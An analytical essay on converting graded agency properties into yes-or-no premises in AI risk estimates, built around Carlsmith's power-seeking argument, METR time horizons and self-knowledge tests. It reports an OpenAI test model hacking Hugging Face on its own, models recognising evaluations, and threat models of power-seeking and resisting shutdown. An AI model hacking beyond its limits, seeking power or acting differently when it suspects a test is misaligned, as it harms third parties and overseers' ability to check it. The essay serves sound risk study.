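# Converting graded agency properties into yes-or-no premises in AI risk estimates

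## How agency enters an estimate of AI catastrophe

Some researchers estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe by listing premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen, giving each one a probability, and multiplying. One premise usually concerns agency, the capacity to pursue goals by planning and acting. For instance, the premise may be that people will build AI systems that "make and execute plans". To use this premise, researchers must decide whether a system that plans reliably for an hour but not for a week counts as making and executing plans. The answer has to be yes or no, but they can only measure how long the system plans reliably.

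Many people give a probability of AI catastrophe without stating the premises behind it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists single figures that run from around 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and also that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Two people at 20% and 2% may disagree about which systems will exist or about how those systems will behave, and a critic can't tell which from the figures alone. The main reason to state premises is to make that disagreement visible. The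 drawback is that each premise has to be a sentence that is either true or false.

### Credences and the chain rule

The numbers in such a list are credences. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Somebody who is 30% confident that the river through their town will pass the four-metre mark this spring has a credence of 0.30 in that claim. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The same person might think that if the river does pass four metres, the levee has a 20% chance of breaking. The chain rule combines the two:

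P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The upright bar means "given". If A is the high river and B is the broken levee, the probability of both is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%. The rule doesn't assume that the river and the levee are independent, because 0.20 is the levee's chance of breaking given a high river. Using its chance of breaking over all springs, dry ones included, would make the answer too low. That chance might be only 6%, and 0.30 × 0.06 is less than 2%, because it discounts for the dry springs twice. With more premises, the third factor is the probability of the third claim given the first two, and so on.

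### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a much-discussed estimate of this kind. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith confined the argument to systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research or hacking. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means planning with a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining or keeping power. He calls a system with all three an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

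The table lists the six premises by their short names from *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023). Each credence is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | What it says | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
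| Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
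| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how well the future can go | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the product as about 5% and asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. That caution was justified, because when he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) cites this number in its review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The note announcing the change has no new credences for the six premises, so a reader can't tell whether he had come to expect capable planners sooner or had become more pessimistic about what they would do. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the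 technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He gave no premises or end date for this estimate, and its wording covers more than power-seeking systems. It shows that he was more worried than in 2021, but it can't replace the 5% at the bottom of the table.

### One number for three properties

Agency enters the estimate in the first premise, at the top of the table. That premise combines a date, a cost and three properties, and Carlsmith gave the combination a single number. He based that number mostly on his own sense of where AI progress was heading. The outside forecasts he set beside it were a model of AI timelines anchored to the human brain, a forecasting platform's dates for human-level machines, and a survey of experts on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. All three concern what machines will be able to do,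 not whether they plan or whether their plans draw on an accurate understanding of power.

Because of the bundling, two forecasters can both estimate 65% but disagree about how likely capable systems are to be agentic. Suppose the first is certain that any system with advanced capability will also plan and be strategically aware, and is 65% confident that the capability arrives in time. The second is 90% confident about the capability, 85% confident that capable systems will plan, and 85% confident that capable planners will be strategically aware, which also gives about 65% (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85). If new evidence then establishes that capable systems do plan, the second forecaster should move up to 76.5%, while the first has no reason to change.

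The incentives premise is also partly about agency. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about this premise came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness will not be very useful, so collections of specialised systems, or networks without those properties, will be used instead.

From the third onward, the premises assume that the systems are agents, but the probabilities still depend on how much agency the forecaster has in mind. A forecaster might put the probability of disempowerment at 10% for systems that can only just plan for long enough to qualify, and at 60% for systems that can follow a plan for years. A single credence, such as the list's 40% for disempowerment, has to average over all the systems that qualify, with more weight on the likelier ones, so it depends on where the threshold for qualifying is set.

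The river works the same way. Raise the mark in the first premise from four metres to five, and the chance of reaching it might fall from 30% to 10%. The levee's chance of breaking, given that the river gets there, might rise from 20% to 50%. The product is now 5%. Somebody who changes the first number and forgets the second gets 2%. (The percentage point missing from the original 6% belongs to floods between four and five metres, which the stricter premise leaves out.)

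Carlsmith's last five credences multiply to 7.9%. If a stricter reading of "agentic planning" lowered the first premise from 65% to 40% and the 7.9% stayed the same, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. But the 7.9% should change too, because it would now be conditional on systems that plan more deeply.

Carlsmith did adjust a credence for a changed condition in a shorter version of the argument, which has three premises at 65%, 35% and 20% and also comes to about 5%. The 35% is for alignment difficulty. It is lower than the 40% in the table because it is not conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives he thought fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. The shorter list is relevant to a separate dispute over whether multiplying many premises biases the answer, but its first premise still combines the same three properties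 at 65%.

He also said he would raise the 5% by a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. One example is power-seeking by systems that fall short of the APS label, which corresponds to the floods between four and five metres.

### The same conditions in other reviews

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) sets the argument up in much the same way. Hadshar reviewed the literature for the research group AI Impacts and interviewed six AI researchers who work on the risk. The argument has four preconditions: AI systems must be highly capable, goal-directed, and situationally aware (aware that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use), and all this must happen in the not-too-distant future. Hadshar thus separates the properties that Carlsmith grouped together, but doesn't put a number on any of them.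 Overall, Hadshar finds the evidence concerning but inconclusive.

Hadshar matched goal-directedness to Carlsmith's agentic planning and situational awareness to his strategic awareness, and noted that the two sets of claims are closely related but not identical. Carlsmith did not require lasting goals, and he counted programs that plan their way through a single game of chess or Go as agentic planners. Hadshar's goal-directed systems "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". A system that plans for an hour therefore meets Carlsmith's definition but, on most readings, not Hadshar's. One of the researchers Hadshar interviewed wouldn't set a threshold for autonomy and said, "I think it's a spectrum".

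Bales and colleagues present the case for power-seeking AI as answers to four questions rather than as a numbered chain of premises. They point out that the argument also assumes AI systems will have goals, and abilities to pursue them, "of some kind". That wording sets no threshold for how much goal pursuit the argument needs. Eric Drexler, a researcher they cite, disputes even this loose assumption, arguing that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.

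### Graded properties and binary claims

A binary claim is either true or false, whereas a graded property, such as a river's height, comes in degrees. Turning a graded property into a binary claim requires a cut-off, the degree at or above which something counts. "The river reached four metres" states its cut-off. "The system is an agentic planner" also looks binary, but it leaves the cut-off unstated. Carlsmith acknowledged that strategic awareness comes in degrees and that similarity to human planning varies along several dimensions, and he accepted an imprecise standard for advanced capability so that the argument could proceed.

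Agency is harder to reduce to a yes-or-no premise than a river's height because it has more than one dimension. Anyone with a gauge can tell which of two floods was higher. Agency includes at least planning depth, which is how long and complex a course of action a system can plan and carry through, and self-knowledge, which is how accurately a system represents its own nature, state and situation. One system might run a month-long software project with almost no representation of its own circumstances, while another might accurately describe how its developers trained it and where it is running, but lose any plan after twenty minutes. Which of them has more agency depends on how one weighs the two dimensions, and anyone who writes a premise that uses only the word "agentic" has chosen a weighting without stating it.

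In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Real borderline cases now exist. CBS News reports that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. Such a hack probably requires planning of some depth. It is much less clear that it requires an accurate understanding of what power would bring, and Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that present systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. A forecaster who must classify the OpenAI model as "APS" or "not APS" will lose information either way.

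How much that matters for the final estimate depends on what information the conversion from degrees to a yes or a no loses, and how much that loss affects later premises. It also depends on what probability the converted premise should get, both when its cut-off is stipulated and when it is left vague.

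## What is measured: planning, self-knowledge and other matters of degree

Philosophers have listed dimensions along which systems can have more or less agency, but mostly leave it to judgement how much of each a system has. Engineers have built tests that score narrower abilities numerically. The meaning of a premise such as "agentic planners will exist" comes from some mixture of these dimensions and tests.

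### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent" leaves out too much. He describes each system by an agency profile, which lists its degree on each of five dimensions without adding them up.

| Dimension | What raises a system's degree | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same states in many situations; at the high end, choosing actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes | All living things; a chess engine |
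| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | All animals; a program that learned a game by trial and reward |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without anybody's help | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Linking decisions over long periods; having learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others | Scrub jays; systems that learn by trial and reward |
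| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which takes beliefs and an ability to reflect on one's reasons | Humans; perhaps some intelligent animals |

The minimum for goal-directedness is very low. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, though a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. Dung follows Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. On that reading, "AI systems will be goal-directed" came true with the first decent chess programs, and a forecaster who gives the premise a probability below 100% must mean a higher degree of goal-directedness.

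Dung holds that a system needs at least a little goal-directedness to have any degree of the other four dimensions. A robot that picks its movements at random could, strictly speaking, act without a prompt and knock things over without help, but Dung argues that such behaviour has no systematic purpose and that real independence requires goals of one's own. Apart from this requirement, he treats the four as conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any selection of them and low on the rest. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, are high on every dimension except efficacy.

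Dimensions that are conceptually independent can still be strongly correlated in real systems. Dung himself expects long-range planning to go with general intelligence, and anyone who multiplies separate probabilities for two dimensions will have to account for such correlations.

He also holds that one system has more agency overall than another only if it has at least as high a degree on every dimension and a higher degree on at least one. If each has a higher degree on some dimension, neither has more agency overall.

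### Four systems on another list

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) keeps autonomy and efficacy, replaces planning with goal complexity, drops intentionality, and adds generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. Goal complexity rises from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and the paper rates four systems, all now old.

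| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools such as browser control) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule for overall comparisons ranks only three of the six possible pairs in this table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude can't be ranked against each other, because Waymo leads on autonomy and efficacy while Claude leads on generality.

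Both lists include efficacy, but they can order two systems differently on it. Dung says that a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy because a person has to act on its text, whereas a program that plays a video game has a little because it acts on a virtual world by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo because text can influence what people do in the real world, while Go moves affect only the game. Both positions are reasonable, but they differ on whether a chatbot or a game-playing program would more easily satisfy a premise that requires "efficacy".

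Agency measured with a formula still depends on definitions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it later observes. A robot with four possible moves has 2 bits of empowerment in an open room, where the moves lead to four different places. The same robot has about 1.6 bits in a narrow corridor, where two of the moves bump into a wall and leave it where it was, so there are three distinguishable results. It has zero if it is stuck in a hole. Wilson and colleagues computed empowerment for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, and got zero, intermediate and high agency by changing the model of the maze that the agent used.

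A system's measured goal-directedness depends as much on the assumed goal as on the environment. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much assuming that it pursues a given goal improves predictions of its behaviour. A cleaning robot that seeks out warm spots would score poorly if tested for the goal of clean floors, but well if tested for the goal of warmth.

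Self-knowledge is on neither list. Dung's intentionality comes closest, since it requires a system to reflect on its own reasons. But a system could do that while being badly wrong about where it is running. Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires some self-knowledge, so a forecaster has to look for it elsewhere.

### Planning depth and the time horizon

The best-known numbers on planning depth come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* assigns each model a "time horizon" in five steps.

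1. METR assembles well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.)
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that gives it tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
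4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, and one can write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so the two horizons are far apart when the curve is shallow.

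OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Those figures imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. The 99% horizon is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A forecaster using this curve to judge how far ahead GPT-5 could plan might put it at half a minute or at more than two hours, depending on the success rate required.

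A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's rate on any one task may be far from 50%. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether the model will succeed therefore comes from which task it is given.

The values have since risen to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 12 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little data to set an upper bound. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, in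 *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the 50% figure at up to 16 hours and objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives about 4 hours for the same model at 80%. Naam also reproduces an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models now available, but that number comes from extrapolating an index of general capability rather than from timed tasks.

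In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but judgement lagged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

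METR stresses that a time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The measure is connected to planning by METR's rule that nobody should be able to split a task into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, while a long debugging job counts as long if each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

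But success also takes knowledge and coding skill. METR's original paper of March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, object that such benchmarks mix intelligence with agency. They would measure agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Their objection is fair if the question is whether a system has lasting goals, since a time horizon is little evidence of that. It matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know how long a plan the system can carry out, whatever the reason for its success.

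The tasks' omissions are a more serious problem for risk estimates. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from real work that METR acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents, they rarely require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. A model seeking power against human opposition would face all three difficulties, so its time horizon on software tasks probably overstates how long a plan it could sustain against such opposition.

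### Tests of self-knowledge

Researchers have tested self-knowledge in several ways, and the results have no common scale. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai et al., 2024) measures situational awareness with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some asked a model to recognise text it had written or predict its own behaviour. Others gave it instructions that it could follow only if it knew certain facts about itself. All 16 models did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below a human baseline on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores. Models trained as chat assistants also beat their base versions on this test, but not on tests of general knowledge, which suggests that self-knowledge should be graded separately from general knowledge.

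Recognising an evaluation is a narrower ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

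Newer models very often consider that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure and the earlier 0.83 are on different scales. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real use, would score 100% on the institute's measure but only 0.5 on the earlier one. Estimating a model's degree of self-knowledge from its suspicions also requires knowing how often it suspects a test when there is none.

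Introspection, a system's access to its own internal states, is harder to test, because a model can produce a plausible report of its "thoughts" by imitating people. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) found the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside the network, added it artificially while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. Since he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, but only with the best settings, including one particular strength of the added pattern. The model failed to detect patterns that were too weak, and its output became garbled when they were too strong.

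Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense is about the effects of gaining or keeping power, and none of these tests measures it. A model might detect every evaluation and still be wrong about what it could do with a bank account or a rented server.

### One system, several degrees

After choosing a property and a test, a forecaster still has to decide which performance counts. OpenAI's reports on its own research agents show how much the answers can differ. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported success rates for everyday work. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take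 a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%.

Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks 16 minutes long, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The equivalent for Google was about nine minutes. The planning depth of OpenAI's agents is therefore a few days at their best, around two hours if they need to succeed only about half the time, and a quarter of an hour if they have to be dependable.

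The 16 minutes are also far below the 4 hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached at an 80% success rate on METR's tasks. The two figures come from different models and measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. That could explain much of the fifteenfold gap, though Naam puts more weight on the messiness of real work.

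Agents' success rates depend on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. From the same data, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A team that used the agents equally for monitoring and for writing serving code would have a 52% success rate, while a team with nine monitoring tasks for every serving task would have a 74% rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth there but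 very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR has also tried measuring long tasks in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*) is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, despite its time horizon of more than two hours.

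The measured degree of an ability also depends on whether a model must succeed repeatedly. Kelly and other Google researchers (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants, the five averaged 86%. Questions about images caused 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions.

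The right one of these degrees to use in an estimate of catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If a system can attempt a break-in a thousand times and failure has no consequences for it, its best performance matters most. If it has to conceal a plan for a year and one slip would expose it, consistent performance matters more. Neither "the system can plan for a week" nor Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning distinguishes the two cases.

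### What arithmetic the scales allow

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Level 4 of autonomy is above level 3, but nothing in the definitions makes the step from 3 to 4 the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Renumbering the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would be consistent with the framework.

This makes averages meaningless. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the first dangerous system will be at level 3, and another sees an even chance of level 2 or level 4. With the original numbers, both expect level 3 on average. With the new numbers, the second expects level 6. The efficacy levels already contain some of this doubtful arithmetic, because they come from a grid that ranks how much a system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is, then in effect adds the two ranks. As a result, level 3 covers a robot with a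 few limited actions, an adviser with moderate influence through people, and a program with near-total control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human working time, which have a true zero and equal units, so a 4-hour horizon is twice a 2-hour one. But equal ratios of human time are not necessarily equal steps for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes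 is in this flat range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

The choice of tasks also affects estimated growth rates. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

Each self-knowledge score is a proportion of a particular set of trials, so a detection rate of 20% is twice a rate of 10% only within the same experiment. A model could gain ten percentage points on Laine and colleagues' questions by getting better at recognising its own writing or at predicting its own behaviour, and there is no reason to count the two as equal gains in self-knowledge.

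An ordinal scale is enough for a yes-or-no premise, because "at least level 3" picks out the same systems however the levels are numbered, as long as their order stays the same. A claim about how steeply risk rises with agency also needs meaningful distances between levels. Even when planning depth is measured in hours, there is more than one way to average it. If a system is equally likely to be a one-hour planner or a hundred-hour planner, its average depth is 50.5 hours, or 10 hours if one averages the logarithms, which fits METR's charts of doublings. A forecaster who looks up the risk at the "average" planning depth will get a different answer from each, and neither has to equal the average of the risks at one hour and at a hundred.

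## How a degree is turned into a yes or a no

A forecaster with a scale of planning depth could pick a point on it and count every system above that point as a planner. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets its cut-offs in words instead of numbers. A verbal cut-off can be based on similarity to a typical case, comparison with people, a task or score, or a dangerous consequence. The paper's definitions use all four kinds, and the choice among them affects the ways in which later premises could still be false.

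### Likeness to human planning

Carlsmith starts from examples of agentic planners, such as someone in New York who plans a trip to San Francisco and then takes it, or someone who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does it. These people use a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by their own criteria. A machine counts as an agentic planner if what it does is "close enough" to this for us to predict its behavior in the same way, whatever algorithm it runs.

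Carlsmith's verdicts on particular systems show roughly where the line falls. AlphaGo is above it, and so is MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it. Thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random are below it. You can predict a thermostat fairly well by supposing it wants the room at 20 degrees, but a person who wanted that would also shut an open window. Carlsmith was undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out long, flexible strategies, but he couldn't tell whether it represents their long-term consequences. A language model that only writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

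AlphaStar shows why a time horizon can't simply replace this test. A long horizon is evidence that a system completes long tasks, but it doesn't show how the system completes them, which is what Carlsmith was unsure about in AlphaStar's case.

Two careful readers can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it plans, because they start from different examples of planning. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report, and his comments appear with Carlsmith's replies in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel thought of planning as running internal simulations to improve on a response, as AlphaGo does when it tries out sequences of moves before playing one. He couldn't see how a feedforward network (one in which signals pass through the layers once, without loops) could do this with fixed weights, however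 large it was. Carlsmith replied that a fixed network could still model the effects of several actions and choose one on that basis, which was all he meant by planning.

Newer evidence narrows the factual part of this dispute. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests of an OpenAI model that had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. An earlier forecast from the same line of work had suggested that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The model did much better on tasks that need several steps of reasoning in a row. A network can evidently do a lot of sequential work internally, but following a chain of look-ups isn't the same as choosing an action for its consequences. Garfinkel had also allowed that a network with loops might plan.

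### Comparison with people

Carlsmith sets the threshold for strategic awareness by comparison with humans. A strategically aware system plans using models of the world that would let it answer certain questions "about as well as humans can", such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't meet this threshold because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars didn't meet it either.

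The wording doesn't specify which humans to use as the standard of comparison. An engineer who runs a data centre could answer a question about resisting a shutdown far better than most people. For advanced capability, Carlsmith did specify "the best humans", but he required superiority only on "some set of tasks", so the strictness of that condition depends on how large the set must be.

Checking whether a model uses its knowledge in planning is harder than checking its answers to questions. One model might explain in conversation why computing power is useful but never use that knowledge when it plans a software project. Another might not mention power when asked, yet still take it into account when planning. A questionnaire would pass the first model and could fail the second, which is the opposite of what Carlsmith's purpose requires.

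### A task or a score

Carlsmith's list of tasks for advanced capability includes scientific research, engineering, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion. A qualifying system must be able to automate the chosen tasks almost fully, although it may consist of many smaller systems working together. For readers who want a sharper line, he prefers the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think AI has to be that capable to be dangerous.

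A pass mark on a test is even clearer, because two people who disagree can run the test. But the same model can pass one test and fail another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. Those two would therefore pass any cut-off on the index that a current model can reach, even though they fail the employee standard. Neither measure was designed to track how much power a system could gain.

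Carlsmith knew that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market and encouraged others to tighten them. He also warned that overly precise versions can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". For example, a premise that required a 40-hour time horizon on software tasks would exclude a system that was mediocre at software but superb at persuasion.

### A dangerous consequence

Carlsmith also explains that his concept of agentic planning is meant to pick out the kind of thinking that makes a certain argument apply to a system. The argument is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that pursues objectives has a reason to seek it. One could therefore define a system as planning enough if the argument applies to it. This cut-off would almost certainly be relevant to the risk.

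Suppose, to take an extreme case, that someone defines an agentic planner as a system that would seek power over people whenever its objectives were slightly wrong. The claim that agentic planners with slightly wrong objectives seek power then has a probability of 100% by definition, but nobody has learned anything about AI. All the uncertainty has moved into the first premise, the claim that such systems will exist. A measured time horizon is no longer enough to show that a system qualifies, because one would also have to know how systems with that horizon behave when their objectives are wrong.

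Moving uncertainty from one premise to another doesn't distort the estimate if the forecaster adjusts every affected probability. Suppose a forecaster decides to count only systems that could permanently disempower humanity if they sought power. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment should then rise to nearly 100%, and his 65% for the first premise should fall, because fewer systems qualify. If the forecaster raises the disempowerment figure but leaves the first premise at 65%, the overall estimate will be about 12.8% instead of 5.1%.

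Carlsmith's actual definition has a milder form of this problem. Garfinkel asked what follows from the fact that a system plans. Carlsmith answered in the Open Philanthropy document that planners with strategic awareness are "by (intentional) definition" in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain power. The later premises can therefore rely on that ability, but the definition doesn't establish that a system will act on the incentives it notices.

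Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato who considers going to the gym, decides to stay in, and plays video games. The couch potato plans and understands what power would bring, but doesn't seek it. Carlsmith agreed that this person meets his definition. He added that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the hard part is building something equally unthreatening that also outperforms humans at science and strategy. His definition leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

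Garfinkel suggested a neater definition, under which a system is APS if it can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Such a prediction is accurate only if the actions really would be likely to have that effect, so every qualifying system would already have a likely route to lasting power. Carlsmith had avoided this by defining advanced capability relative to the world of 2021, because defences may have improved by the time such systems exist, and the systems may not get much power. He also objected that Garfinkel's definition would include systems that make predictions without pursuing any objective.

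### Concessions and requests for clarity

Carlsmith concedes that strategic awareness comes in degrees. He also says that he deliberately set a low bar for capability, so that it includes systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and he asks readers to bear this in mind when they choose probabilities. He knew of no good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for risk, and he doubted that one exists. If he is right, every threshold excludes some dangerous systems or includes some harmless ones. He chose to include harmless ones, which makes the first premise more probable and should make the later ones less probable.

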